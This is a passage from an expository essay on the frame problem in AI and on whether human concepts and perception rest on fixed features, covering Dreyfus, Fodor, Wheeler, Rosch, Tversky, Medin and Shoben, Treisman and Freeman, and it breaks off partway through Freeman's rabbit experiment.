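Even if anything may be relevant, a system can have access to everything it knows without going through it all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a search engine, which finds every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin", out of several billion, in a fraction of a second. It adds that the real difficulty is working out that bananas and mandolins are the things to look up. An index is less help with properties of the whole belief system, since these depend on how beliefs fit together. A program could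 in principle compute how much a new belief disturbs the others, but a million beliefs form about 500 billion pairs, and far more groups of three or more, so an exact calculation is impractical. An approximation might still be good enough, and people presumably rely on one.

Fodor also attacked the default rule that actions leave most things unchanged. In his example, every particle in the universe is a "fridgeon", but only while his fridge is on. Switching the fridge off therefore changes an astronomical number of facts, since every particle stops being a fridgeon. A logician can state this effect in one line, but the example shows that the default is reasonable only with a suitable choice of features, which the logic doesn't supply. Dreyfus had drawn a similar lesson from Wittgenstein's chair.

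### The regress of frames

Minsky's frames were supposed to help with relevance by listing what normally matters in a type of situation. Dreyfus argues that they only move the problem elsewhere. With a birthday party as the example, his argument runs as follows:

1. A program stores millions of facts, of which only a few matter now.
2. To pick these out, it consults a frame that lists what matters at a birthday party.
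3. To choose this frame over others, it must recognize that the situation is a birthday party.
4. It recognizes the party by features such as candles and wrapped parcels.
5. Candles also appear at funerals and during power cuts, so the program needs a frame for the wider situation to determine which features to look for and how to interpret them.
6. To choose that frame, it must recognize the wider situation, which takes it back to step 3.

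Dreyfus illustrated the problem with an example from vision in a 1992 passage that Wheeler quotes in *Cognition in Context* (2008). To identify two dots in a picture as eyes, a program must already have recognized a face. To recognize the face, it must distinguish features such as hair from shadows, which requires a still broader context, such as a domestic scene. Wheeler traces this regress to the use of context-free elements. If the elements have no built-in relevance to any context, something else has to assign it. If that also consists of context-free elements, their relevance has to be assigned too. Wheeler also cites Terence Horgan and John Tienson's related worry that a system is supposed to retrieve only relevant items but cannot judge whether an item is relevant until it has retrieved it.

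The regress is vicious only if every selection depends on a further representation that must itself be selected. At the lowest level, a computer's processor carries out an instruction without looking up another on how to do so. Similarly, a program could have each feature activate every frame in which that feature has occurred, then select the most active frame. Candles would activate the frames for parties, funerals and power cuts, but wrapped parcels would make the party frame the most active. The dots and the face could also support each other, much as Papert's two equations together determine both unknowns.

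Dreyfus's argument therefore rules out a system in which representations do all the selecting, but not every system that has representations. He also needs the regress to stop somewhere, since people do recognize parties. A system can easily avoid the regress by simply acting, as R1 did, but R1 took the bomb with it. It is harder to explain how a process can select well across an open-ended range of situations without relying on anything further.

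### Rules of thumb that are good enough

Perhaps nobody solves the relevance problem perfectly. Novice chess players often miss consequences they had enough information to foresee. Simon called human rationality bounded because people have limited time and memory, so they settle for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. A robot might similarly consider only facts it has used recently and act after one second, regardless of what it has found. Such limits explain why thinking stops and why it sometimes stops too soon.

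Fodor objected that appealing to human limits doesn't explain where those limits fall. Wheeler develops the objection into a dilemma. If a rule of thumb applies only in some contexts, the system has to determine when to use it, which raises the original problem again. If the rule applies everywhere, we have no reason to expect the facts it leaves out to be the irrelevant ones.

A rule can select relevant facts without judging relevance if evolution or learning has fitted it to the environment. For example, if facts that were useful a minute ago tend to be useful again, a memory that ranks facts by recent use will often produce relevant ones. Language models, discussed later, also select by a learned process. This works only if the world has enough regularities of the right kind. Wheeler argues that AI researchers had mostly tested their methods in closed worlds like microworlds, where the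 designer could choose the rules to suit. Success there is poor evidence that the same rules would work in open-ended contexts.

### Competition for a global workspace

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan and the psychologist Bernard Baars offered a different answer in 2005. According to Conscious Entities' *global workspace beats frame problem* (2010), they pointed out that the original frame problem arose in systems that could draw conclusions only through formal logic. They instead used Baars's global workspace theory, in which many specialist processes work in parallel and compete for access to a shared workspace. The workspace broadcasts the winning contribution to all the processes, and a new round begins.

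One of Dennett's robots built on this plan would broadcast its intention to pull out the wagon. A specialist process for loads would respond with the prediction that everything on the wagon will move, while the one for wall colours would stay inactive. The next broadcast would include the moving bomb, which would trigger a specialist for explosions. No central process would have to search the robot's knowledge or consult a list of relevant specialists. The theory thus gives a plausible account of how a fact from any field can come up when needed, and it avoids the regress.

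The robot still makes many comparisons, but it makes them simultaneously, which requires a lot of parallel hardware. The brain arguably has that. A more serious assumption is that the competition favours what matters. The plan involves the wagon's wheels as much as its load, so a specialist for wheels might win the first round, and the robot would then work through the same trivia as R1D1. Something has to adjust how strongly each specialist competes. Learning could do this, but then much of what explains relevance is the learning rather than the workspace. Fodor was concerned with the effects of a whole belief system, and it isn't obvious that a series of broadcasts, each with limited content, could capture them.

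### Mechanisms that bring their context with them

Wheeler divides the frame problem in two. The intra-context problem is how a machine can act flexibly within a given context. The inter-context problem is how it can adapt to new contexts when there is no fixed list of them.

Wheeler addresses the intra-context problem with special-purpose mechanisms that link the nervous system, the body and the environment. His main example is Barbara Webb's robot model of how a female cricket finds a mate by following the male's song. The eardrum nearer the sound vibrates more strongly, so the cricket turns towards that side. Two nerve cells, one for each ear, connect the eardrums to movement. Their activity decays at a rate that matches the rhythm of the male's song, so sounds with another rhythm don't produce the right movements. The cricket doesn't have to process sounds in general and then decide which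 are relevant, because the mechanism, in Wheeler's words, "brings a context of activity along with it".

The regress cannot start in the cricket, but the cricket performs only one task, in response to one fixed pattern. Dreyfus objects that Rodney Brooks's insect-like robots avoid the frame problem without solving it, because they too respond only to fixed features. In reply to a similar worry, Wheeler suggests that people may acquire such mechanisms through learning as well as evolution. That would give people a much larger repertoire than a cricket's, but it would not explain how they switch between mechanisms as circumstances change.

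Wheeler's answer to the inter-context problem is continuous reciprocal causation, in which each part of a system constantly affects many others and is affected by them. No part has a fixed job, so the whole can reorganize itself in a new context. Wheeler accepts that one cannot explain such a system in terms of representations. His proposal would explain the system's flexibility, but not what makes its reorganization appropriate to the context. The parts of a storm also affect one another continuously, but a storm doesn't respond to what is relevant. Dreyfus complains that on this point Wheeler, in his 2005 book, asks readers to trust his "informed intuitions".

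Dreyfus's main objection is that Wheeler keeps representations. Wheeler allows for "action-oriented" ones, which describe the surroundings only as they bear on a particular action. His example is a robot that Nicolas Franceschini and colleagues built to reach a light without hitting obstacles. As the robot moves, its motion detectors supply a temporary map of obstacles. It combines this map with the direction of the light to choose a heading, and it builds a new map for each move. Dreyfus replaces "beliefs" with "representations" in Wheeler's own statement of the frame problem, so that the problem becomes how the system retrieves just the relevant representations. He concludes that giving representations any role at all has so far led to a dead end.

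This objection applies to a system that has to search a store of representations. Franceschini's robot has no such store, because it makes each map for the next move and then discards it. But its designers decided in advance that only obstacles and a light would matter, so the robot never has to work out what is relevant. Dreyfus is therefore wrong to blame the problem on representations as such, but right that making them action-oriented does not solve it.

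Dreyfus says that people always find themselves in a situation that already has meaning for them, so they never have to add relevance to neutral facts. Wheeler calls this account "radically incomplete" as cognitive science until someone describes a mechanism that could produce what it describes. His later reply, *Naturalizing Dasein and other (Alleged) Heresies*, distinguishes constitutive understanding, which clarifies what a phenomenon is, from enabling understanding, which identifies the causes that make it possible. Dreyfus's descriptions of everyday life mostly provide the first kind, while the frame problem requires the second. Dreyfus accepted the challenge to supply a mechanism and turned to Walter Freeman's model of the rabbit's sense of smell, in which each significant experience reshapes the whole pattern of brain activity. (The evidence for this model is below, with other work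 on the brain.) He conceded that a program based on it would also need a detailed model of a body with needs and desires like ours, and he thought there was no chance of building one.

In Dreyfus's account, people respond to a change if such changes have proved significant in the past. A teacher in a classroom ignores the chalk dust in the corners but opens a window when the room gets too warm. Other situations that have been relevant before stay at the edge of awareness and draw attention when needed. This account works well for familiar kinds of relevance, but less well for Dreyfus's own example of the horse with an allergy to goldenrod. A gambler who has never known an allergy to affect a race can still see that this one might. Dreyfus says this ability no longer seems mysterious once we think of people as engaged with the world through skilled coping, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia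 of Philosophy notes, he doesn't explain how people figure out what is relevant in these cases. An obvious explanation is that the gambler combines two facts he knows separately, that goldenrod grows beside the track and that allergies make it hard to breathe. McCarthy thought people needed facts as well as skills to make this kind of inference.

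## Are human concepts made of fixed features?

To combine a fact about goldenrod with a fact about allergies, a person seems to need the same concept of allergy in both thoughts. On the oldest theory, a concept is a definition, a list of features that every member of a category has and nothing else has in full. For example, a triangle is a closed plane figure with three straight sides. Leibniz's alphabet of thoughts would work only if every concept had a definition like this.

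In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asked his readers to look for something common to everything we call a game. Many board games have winners and losers, but a child who throws a ball against a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. Chess takes skill, while some dice games take only luck. Wittgenstein found no feature common to all games. He found only overlapping similarities, which he called family resemblances because they are like the build, eyes and gait that recur among members of a family.

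The psychologists Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis made this observation measurable in *Family Resemblances* (1975). They describe a category whose four members have the features AB, BC, CD and DE. Each member shares a feature with at least one other, but no feature belongs to all four. If we weight each feature by the number of members that have it, B, C and D count 2 each, and A and E count 1 each. Adding the weights gives the two middle members a score of 4 and the outer two a score of 3. Rosch and Mervis predicted that people would consider members with higher scores more typical.

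Rosch and Mervis tested this on 120 items, 20 from each of six categories: furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. Four hundred students listed the attributes of six items each, with ninety seconds per item. Four of the categories had just one attribute that applied to all 20 items, and the other two had none. Most of the shared attributes were too broad to define a category, since "you eat it" applies to much besides fruit. But the family resemblance scores closely matched other students' ratings of how typical each item was, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, and the five least typical had two. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people feel sure a definition exists because they think of the best examples, which have a lot in common.

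Correlations like these don't show that shared features make an item typical, so Rosch and Mervis also made up categories of letter strings in which they could control the overlap. People learned the strings with more overlap more easily, recognized them faster and rated them as more typical.

This work abandons strict definitions but keeps discrete features, each of which adds a fixed amount to an item's score. Rosch and Mervis knew that this was a simplification. They wrote that context may always affect how people perceive an attribute, in which case discrete attributes "may be an analytic myth". They wanted to show that one can explain typicality without considering how attributes interact. Their method also couldn't reveal much about context, because it treats "has legs" as a single attribute whether a student wrote it about a chair or a piano.

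Features also seem compatible with vague boundaries. In *Natural categories* (1978), thirty students judged 540 pairs such as "apple–fruit" in two sessions. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, but they disagreed about bookends, and often changed their answers from one session to the next. Hampton, Dubois and Yeh explain such results by proposing that people compare an item to a prototype, a representation of the typical member, and accept it if the similarity passes some threshold. On their account, both the threshold and the concept a person retrieves can vary between occasions. The features stay fixed only if the threshold alone varies.

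### Similarity as a sum of features

If concepts consist of weighted features, it should be possible to calculate how similar two things are. The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed the standard formula, called the contrast model. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, writes the similarity of a to b as

s(a,b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A)

where A and B are the sets of features of the two objects. A∩B contains the features they share, A−B those that only a has, and B−A those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. If the prominence of a set is the total prominence of its members, the formula is a weighted sum, like the score for flats.

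The model explains why similarity, unlike distance on a map, can depend on direction. Of 69 Israeli students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Tversky thought that people focus on the subject of a comparison, so its distinctive features count more (α > β). Suppose the shared features have a prominence of 6, those of North Korea alone 2, and those of China alone 5, because the students know more about China. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2:

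- North Korea to China: 6 − 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 3.4
- China to North Korea: 6 − 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.6

If someone asks how similar the two countries are to each other, neither is the subject. Setting α and β both to 0.5 then gives a similarity of 2.5 in either direction. Across 21 pairs of countries, students on average rated the less prominent country as more similar to the more prominent one than the other way round, as the model predicts.

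The weights can also change with the question. When Tversky asked one group of students which of two pairs of countries was more similar, 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. When he asked another group which pair was more different, 70% also chose the two Germanys. If difference were just a lack of similarity, most of the second group should have chosen Ceylon and Nepal. The students knew many features that the Germanys shared and many that distinguished them, and they may have given shared features more weight when judging similarity than when judging difference.

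Tversky also tested whether the features people list can predict their judgments of similarity. Forty students listed 324 features of 12 vehicles, and 48 others rated the similarity of every pair. When the model took account of how often people mentioned each feature, its predictions correlated at 0.87 with the ratings. This is good evidence for features, since the people who listed them did not also judge similarity.

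In another experiment, Tversky changed the set of objects under comparison. He asked two groups of 35 students which of three countries was most similar to Austria. Both groups could choose Sweden or Hungary, but the third option differed:

| Third option | Chose Sweden | Chose Hungary | Chose the third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

Tversky's explanation is that a feature counts for more when it helps to sort the objects being compared. When Poland is one of the choices, it pairs naturally with Hungary, which leaves Austria with Sweden. When Norway replaces Poland, it pairs with Sweden, which leaves Austria with Hungary. Austria's features are the same in both sets, but their weights change.

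The effect in the Austrian case is unusually large, since the average over 20 such comparisons was 9 percentage points. A simpler explanation for it is that Norway split Sweden's vote because the two countries are alike. Sweden and Norway together received 40%, against 49% for Sweden alone, and a drop of that size could easily be chance in groups of 35. According to FORRT's *Features of similarity*, an entry in a replication database, Evers and Lakens (2014) found an average effect of 4.75%. When they ruled out vote-splitting, the effect was only 0.41% and not statistically significant. Vote-splitting doesn't so easily explain Tversky's results with drawings of faces. When students chose the face most like a neutral one from one frowning and two smiling faces, 44% chose the frowning face. With two frowning faces and one smiling one, 80% chose the smiling face, so at most 20% chose a frowning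 one. Still, the evidence that a comparison set changes the weights of features is weaker than Tversky's best-known example suggests.

Even a large effect of this kind would leave the list of features unchanged, and a follower of Dreyfus would object to the list itself. Tversky acknowledged that people know a great deal about any object, and that for a given task they first "extract and compile" a short list of relevant features. The contrast model applies only once they have this list, so it assumes the relevance problem is already solved. *On the similarity of features* adds that people identify features by judging similarity, so nobody can define the features in advance or independently of context. For example, to count wheels as a feature that trains and bicycles share, one must already see their rather different wheels as alike. The vehicle study shows that the model can still be useful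 despite this circularity, because one can measure features and similarity separately. But the model can't be a complete theory of similarity if it depends on prior judgments of similarity.

### Skunks, basketballs and spoons

In 1982, Lawrence Barsalou tested whether context affects which properties of a thing come to mind. People read a sentence containing a noun, then verified as fast as they could that the thing it named had a certain property. A relevant sentence made little difference to how quickly they confirmed that a skunk smells, but they were quicker to confirm that a roof can be walked on when the sentence described someone on a roof. Similarly, few people think of a basketball's ability to float until someone needs a life preserver.

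Barsalou concluded that concepts contain both context-independent properties, which a word activates on every occasion and which form its core meaning, and context-dependent properties, which it activates only in a relevant context. The evidence for context-dependent properties is stronger, because similar response times after two kinds of sentence do not establish that a word activates a property on every occasion.

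Context also affects which members of a category seem typical. Medin and Shoben (1988), in *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination*, describe an earlier experiment in which people read "Mary was very fond of ducks" faster after reading that Mary saw a bird swimming than after reading that she looked at a bird on a telephone wire. People read about typical birds faster than about atypical ones only after a neutral sentence. In another study, American students rated how typical things were from a particular point of view, such as that of a French person or a housewife. Students who took the same point of view agreed with each other, but those who took different ones agreed little. The typicality ratings that Rosch and Mervis explained so well may therefore describe what people think when nobody has supplied a context.

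Medin and Shoben's experiments test a precise theory of how concepts combine, the modification model of Edward Smith and Daniel Osherson. In this model, a noun has several dimensions, such as colour and shape, and each dimension has votes for its possible values. "Apple" might have 25 votes for red and 5 for green. An adjective moves all the votes on its own dimension to one value and makes that dimension more important, but does not change the other dimensions. The model then calculates similarity with a version of Tversky's formula.

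This explains why a brown apple is a poor example of an apple but a good example of a brown apple. Suppose a brown apple has all 30 of its colour votes on brown. None of them match the colour votes for "apple", so the 30 unmatched votes on each side are subtracted, giving a colour score of 0 − 30 − 30 = −60. All 30 match the votes for "brown apple", giving a score of +60 if colour now counts double.

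But the model implies that dimensions are independent. If a metal spoon is a more typical spoon than a wooden one, it must also be a more typical large spoon, because "large" affects only the votes for size. Medin and Shoben tested this with 20 nouns, each with two pairs of opposing adjectives, and analysed ratings from 25 students. These were the average ratings of typicality for spoons:

| | Wooden | Metal |
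|---|---|---|
| Large | 7.14 | 4.68 |
| Small | 2.44 | 7.44 |

Overall, the students considered metal spoons more typical than wooden ones, but among large spoons they considered wooden ones more typical. Presumably they were thinking of wooden spoons for stirring pots and metal spoons for eating. Ratings for 19 of the 20 nouns broke the rule in this way. Of all the model's predictions about the order of ratings, 63% were wrong, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

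As with the staircase light, one can restore a weighted sum by adding a feature, such as "large and wooden". Medin and Shoben reply that people couldn't store all the features this would require. A bird's size, for example, is related to its colour, its song, its type of foot, the colour of its eggs and whether it migrates. They think people more likely work out such connections from remembered examples when they need them. If so, stored information can still explain concepts even though features aren't independent, but much of that information may be about particular birds and spoons rather than general features.

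Context also seems to affect what a feature is, as well as what it contributes. In a second experiment, 46 students saw sets of three adjectives paired with the same noun and chose the two most similar combinations. Given white, grey and black, 73% chose white and grey for hair, but only 43% did for clouds, where 57% chose grey and black. In 13 of the 16 sets, choices shifted by at least 20 percentage points between nouns.

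Splitting an adjective into simpler features can explain some of these shifts. People judged brass and gold to be relatively similar for railings, and gold and silver for coins, perhaps because colour matters more for railings and monetary value for coins. Medin and Shoben accept this as a possible account of the metals but doubt that it works generally. Grey and black clouds are alike because both are associated with storms, which is a fact about causes, not shades of colour. A defender could legitimately add "a sign of storms" as a feature, but then similarity between colours depends on knowledge of the weather, and it becomes hard to say in advance what other features might be needed.

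### Who chooses the features?

Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in 1985 that people use their theories about the world to select a concept's features. They pointed out that plums and lawnmowers have indefinitely many properties in common, such as weighing less than 1,000 kilograms, weighing less than 1,001 kilograms, and being unable to hear well. Without some way to decide which properties count, similarity can't explain why some things belong together in a concept. A theory can also connect a case to a concept when the two share no obvious feature. If a party guest jumps into the pool fully dressed, we may conclude that he is drunk, although that behavior was probably never part of our concept of drunkenness.

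Dreyfus would agree with much of this, since on this view people pick out features against a background of understanding. But Murphy and Medin's background consists of theories, in a loose sense that includes everyday beliefs about causes. This is closer to Husserl's view that the background is a system of beliefs. It also leaves the relevance problem unsolved, because something has to bring the right theory to mind. To see that the guest is drunk, for example, a person has to draw on beliefs about alcohol and judgment rather than beliefs about swimming.

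Philippe Schyns, Robert Goldstone and Jean-Pierre Thibaut argued in 1998 that people don't start with a complete stock of features, and that learning a new category can create features the learner didn't have before. In an experiment by Schyns and Luc Rodet, people learned to classify pictures of imaginary "Martian cells", and the features they found in the same pictures depended on the order in which they learned the categories. One category had a blob x, another had a blob y, and a third had x and y side by side. People who learned the x and y categories first tended to treat the third as a combination, and accepted new cells in which the two blobs were apart. People who learned the third category first tended to treat the joined shape as a single feature, and did not accept such cells.

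A defender of fixed features can say that both groups built new combinations out of older elements such as edges and patches of light. At some level this must be true, because everything anyone sees arrives through a fixed set of receptors in the eye. But a patch of light is not part of anyone's concept of a chair in the way that having a seat is. If the only fixed elements are that basic, they are not the parts of concepts that Leibniz, and later the designers of frames, wanted features to be. The experiment counts against a fixed list of features but not against features in general, because a newly learned feature can still be discrete and keep its meaning from then on.

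### Is there a stable core?

If context affects which properties come to mind, how much they count and perhaps what they are, there may be nothing in a concept that stays the same. Daniel Casasanto and Gary Lupyan (2011) take this view in *Ad hoc cognition*. They suggest that the stability of concepts is an illusion, and that people construct every concept and word meaning afresh each time they use it, depending on the cue, such as a word, and on the physical, social and linguistic context. On this view, no idea is ever the same twice, and communication succeeds because it only has to be good enough. Barsalou had used the term "ad hoc" for categories that people make up for a purpose, such as things to save from a burning house. Casasanto and Lupyan extend it to ordinary concepts like "chair".

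Yee and Thompson-Schill (2016), in *Putting concepts into context*, similarly argue that it may be impossible to draw a line between a concept and its context. They also note that researchers on meaning have typically counted an effect as informative only if it appears in a variety of contexts. Setting aside whatever varies will inevitably make the concept of a lemon look constant. Collecting only cases of variation would create the opposite bias.

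The philosopher Edouard Machery defends the view that concepts are stable. His *Précis of Doing without Concepts* (2009) defines a concept, in the psychological sense, as a body of knowledge in long-term memory that people use by default when they make judgments about something. They retrieve this knowledge quickly and in every context, but can also draw on other knowledge when a situation calls for it. The skunk's smell fits this account well, and so does the basketball, if the fact that it floats belongs to the other knowledge. Machery thinks that people typically have several default bodies of knowledge about the same category (a prototype, a set of remembered examples and a theory) rather than a definition. Because these have little in common, he proposes that psychologists stop using the word "concept".

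*Concepts as Pluralistic Hybrids* proposes that a person has several concepts of the same category, and that each concept typically links different kinds of information. It argues that the information a person uses depends heavily on context, and denies that most thinking relies on any default body of knowledge.

It is hard to design an experiment that would settle this. If people retrieve a property equally fast in two contexts, Casasanto and Lupyan can say that the contexts had too much in common, and if people retrieve it in only one of them, Machery can say that it was never part of the default. The dispute would be easier to test if each side named a property and a range of contexts in advance. Machery would have to predict, for instance, that "sour" comes to mind just as quickly when someone uses a lemon as a ball.

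The two sides are also partly talking about different stages, storage and retrieval. People must store something about lemons, or they could learn nothing about them, but they never think of everything they know about lemons at once. So the memory could be fairly stable while the thoughts it helps produce differ each time. Casasanto and Lupyan's evidence mostly concerns the thoughts. Supporting Dreyfus's claim about context-free elements would require showing that the memory has no stable elements either, and variation in what people retrieve can't show that alone.

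In *Ad hoc concepts and linguistic relativity*, Athanasopoulos, Flecken and Vanek (2026) extend the idea of ad hoc concepts to research on whether the language people speak influences how they think. They argue that the results can be reinterpreted as evidence about concepts that people construct in context. If speakers of two languages differ in one task but not in another, the reason could be that language is one of several influences on a temporary concept. But the speakers could also share a stable core concept, with language affecting only what they add to it, so the reinterpretation does not decide between Machery and his opponents.

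### Fodor's atoms and the pet fish

Fodor explained the stability of concepts differently. In a 1998 book, he argued that most concepts that correspond to single words are atoms, meaning that they have no internal features. The concept DOG is a mental symbol that means dog because of a lawlike connection between dogs and the symbol, not because it contains "barks" or "has four legs". Two people can therefore share the concept even if they disagree about everything that dogs do. The experiments on context are compatible with this view. They show that people call up different beliefs about basketballs in different situations, but Fodor did not count those beliefs as part of the concept BASKETBALL.

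One of Fodor's main arguments against prototypes was the pet fish problem, which goes back to a paper that Osherson and Smith published in 1981. A guppy is not a typical pet, since typical pets are cats and dogs, and it's not a typical fish either. Yet it is a very typical pet fish. The argument from this example runs as follows:

1. People can understand indefinitely many new combinations of concepts, so the content of a combination must depend on the contents of its parts.
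2. The prototype of "pet fish" doesn't follow from the prototypes of "pet" and "fish".
3. Therefore prototypes are not the contents of concepts.

The modification model can explain brown apples but has more difficulty with pet fish. Medin and Shoben observe that most pets have fur and pet fish have scales, so the two nouns supply conflicting values. Pet fish also seem to be smaller and more brightly coloured than typical fish, while pet mice are about the same size as other mice and nearly always white. So "pet" can't make a fixed change to the size and colour of whatever it modifies. If it changed only where the animal lives, the model would wrongly predict that a typical pet fish looks like a typical fish, such as a cod, but lives in a home.

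People presumably know what pet fish look like because they have seen some. Defenders of prototypes can therefore say that people combine the prototypes for "pet" and "fish" as well as they can, then correct the result from experience. This is plausible for pet fish, but in Fodor's view it concedes the main point. Someone who has never seen a pet fish still understands the phrase as applying to whatever is both a pet and a fish. Many phrases also have no prototype. The phrase "a pet whose owner was not born on a Tuesday" is perfectly clear, but it would be strange to ask for a typical example. This is a good argument that concepts are more than prototypes. It doesn't show that concepts have no features, because a concept could include both a prototype and something simpler that combines in a regular way.

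Atomism also has trouble explaining how people learn concepts. If a concept has no parts, nobody can learn it by combining simpler ones. In the 1970s Fodor accepted that most such concepts must be innate, which is hard to believe of a concept like CARBURETTOR. He later tried to weaken this conclusion by suggesting that people may be born only with a tendency to acquire the concept from experience with typical examples. On this view, typical features help explain how people learn a concept but are not part of it.

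The bigger problem is that atomic concepts explain few of the results that interest psychologists. An atomic SPOON doesn't explain why people expect large spoons to be wooden. Machery, in an interview with 3:AM, said that philosophers such as Fodor had misunderstood the point of the psychology of concepts. Fodor could answer that he was explaining what thoughts are about, not how people classify things, and that both are worth explaining. But people must still store the beliefs he removed from concepts and retrieve the right ones. An atomic BASKETBALL doesn't contain the information that basketballs float, so something else must supply it when a boat sinks. Fodor himself doubted that anyone knew how computation over symbols could supply the relevant information.

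## Do perception and the brain work with separate features?

The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty (1945), in *Phenomenology of Perception*, denied that even a colour such as red is the same wherever it appears. If it were, a defender of fixed elements could start with simple features such as colours and lines, and hope to build up to complicated things such as basketballs and spoons, whose features nobody can list once and for all. His example is a red patch on a carpet. The patch looks red only in relation to the shadow across it and the light around it, and only if it is big enough to have a colour at all. Its colour is also a "woolly red", which would not be the same red on anything but a carpet.

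### Wholes and parts

Merleau-Ponty attacked what psychologists called the constancy hypothesis, the assumption that each point of a stimulus produces its own sensation regardless of what surrounds it. He pointed out that making a sound louder can lower its pitch, and that a red surface looks evenly red even though sensitivity to colour varies so much across the retina that parts of it should look orange or colourless. He thought psychologists made an "experience error". They know that a carpet has a colour and a texture, so they assume that the experience of a carpet has the same two parts. But someone can see that a crystal has a regular shape without counting its sides.

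This is good evidence that how a colour looks depends on its surroundings. But the visual system could still handle colour and texture separately, with the two processes influencing each other before anyone is aware of the result. Experiments that measure speed and errors reveal more about these earlier stages.

An experiment that James Pomerantz and colleagues published in 1977 supports Merleau-Ponty. People saw four diagonal lines and had to find the one that slanted the other way. The experimenters then added an identical right-angled corner to each line, so that one slant produced a triangle and the other an arrow. The corners themselves carried no information about which item was different, yet people found it in less than half the time. If people perceived the parts first and assembled them afterwards, the extra lines should not have helped.

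A defender of features can answer that triangles are closed and arrows are not, and that the visual system detects closure directly. Pomerantz called such properties emergent features. Adding closure to the list of features explains the result, and is like adding "both switches are up" in the staircase example. But closure is a property of a whole arrangement of lines, so the experiment counts against a list that contains only small parts, not against features in general.

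Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade found evidence in 1980 that vision begins with separate features. They asked people to look for a target among up to 30 coloured letters. When a single feature distinguished the target, as when it was the only blue letter, the number of other letters barely affected how long people took. When only a combination of features distinguished it, as with a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, each extra letter added about 29 milliseconds if the target was there and 67 if it was not. Treisman and Gelade concluded that people register colours and shapes separately across the whole scene, then use attention to join them at one place at a time.

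Without attention, the features can end up in the wrong combinations. Treisman and Hilary Schmidt later flashed coloured letters at people who were busy with another task, and people often reported the colour of one letter with the shape of another. If the red of a T can appear on an O, perception can separate a colour from the thing that has it. Merleau-Ponty might reply that a brief flash is not normal perception. He similarly suggested that people who concentrate on the two lines of the Müller-Lyer figure until they look equal may have replaced the original experience with a different one. This reply would defend his description of ordinary experience, but not a claim about the processes behind it. Search times are weaker evidence for separate features than these errors are, because researchers later found that people can spot some combinations, such as a certain colour at a certain depth,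 about as fast as single features.

Reading is another case where a whole affects its parts. In 1969, Gerald Reicher briefly showed people a word such as WORK, a jumble of the same letters, or a K alone, then asked whether the letter in that position had been K or D. Both letters complete a word, so knowing how words are spelled didn't help people guess. They were still more accurate when the letter had appeared in a word than when it had appeared alone.

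In 1981, James McClelland and David Rumelhart showed that a model built from features can produce this effect. Their model has units for line segments, for letters in each of four positions, and for 1,179 four-letter words. Suppose a blot covers part of the last letter of WORK, and the visible segments fit both K and R:

1. The segments in the last position excite K and R equally.
2. The letters W, O and R in the first three positions excite every word that begins with them, including WORK, WORD and WORM.
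3. WORK also gets support from the K in the last position, so it becomes more active than WORD or WORM. R supports no word here, because WORR isn't one.
4. WORK sends excitation back to its own letters, including K.
5. K becomes more active than R and suppresses it.

The model also explains why people perceive letters well in a made-up word like MAVE. No unit stands for MAVE, but the units for HAVE, SAVE and MOVE become partly active and support most of its letters.

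The word changes how active the K unit is without changing what the unit stands for. It does not affect the line segments, because McClelland and Rumelhart left out feedback to them. So a whole can influence the perception of its parts even if the parts are context-free. However, the model handles only one typeface, whose segments the programmers chose in advance. A fixed list of segments is harder to defend for handwriting, where it may be impossible to tell which strokes belong to which letter without some idea of the word.

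### One neuron per feature

If vision uses features, the brain must represent them somehow. Starting in the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Cells they called "simple" fired only when a line or edge had a particular tilt and position. Cells they called "complex" responded to a particular tilt over a wider area. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that each complex cell receives signals from many simple cells that prefer the same tilt. This suggested that further stages might detect corners, then shapes, then objects.

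Horace Barlow turned this idea into a "neuron doctrine" in 1972. He argued that perception consists in the activity of a fairly small number of high-level neurons, each standing for something about as complex as a word's meaning. Critics often attack a more extreme version, in which a single "grandmother cell" fires only for one's grandmother. *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (Rossion and Taubert, 2017) calls that version a straw man, because researchers had long proposed that primates recognize faces through the combined activity of many cells.

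The best candidates for grandmother cells are in the human medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. *Simple and complex cells revisited* (2023) describes cells in this region that respond to very different pictures of one person, such as Jennifer Aniston, and in some cases to the person's written name. But researchers can show a patient only a hundred or so pictures, while the patient knows thousands of people and places. If each cell responded to just one of these, researchers would almost never find the right picture for it, so the cells they find probably respond to other things as well.

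Even the detectors in visual cortex do not work alone. Suppose cell A prefers vertical lines, cell B prefers lines tilted by 30 degrees, and both fire faster at brighter lines. Their firing rates, in spikes per second, might be:

| | Cell A | Cell B |
|---|---|---|
| Faint vertical line | 10 | 4 |
| Bright line tilted by 30 degrees | 10 | 25 |

Cell A fires at the same rate in both cases, so its rate alone does not indicate the tilt. The ratio of the two cells' rates does, because a change in brightness scales both rates equally. Here the tilt is a feature of the population, which means that many cells carry it together and no single cell does.

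Smell depends on populations of receptors. According to *Understanding Categorical Learning in Neural Circuits Through the Primary Olfactory Cortex* (2022), mice have an estimated 1,500 genes for odour receptors, each receptor responds to a range of chemical features, and each feature activates a range of receptors.

### Freeman's rabbits

Walter Freeman, a neuroscientist at Berkeley, spent more than thirty years studying smell. Freeman (1991), in *The Physiology of Perception*, describes his group's main experiment, which went as follows:

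1. The researchers attached a grid of 60 to 64 electrodes, half a millimetre apart, to a rabbit's olfactory bulb, which receives signals from the nose.
2. They used rewards to train the rabbit to recognize several odours and to lick or chew when it smelled them.
3. They recorded from all the electrodes at once as the rabbit breathed. Each electrode measured the average excitation of thousands of nearby cells, not the firing of any one cell.
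4. When the rabbit inhaled a familiar odour, the irregular traces became more regular until it exhaled. They all rose and fell almost together, but the wave was higher at some electrodes than at others.
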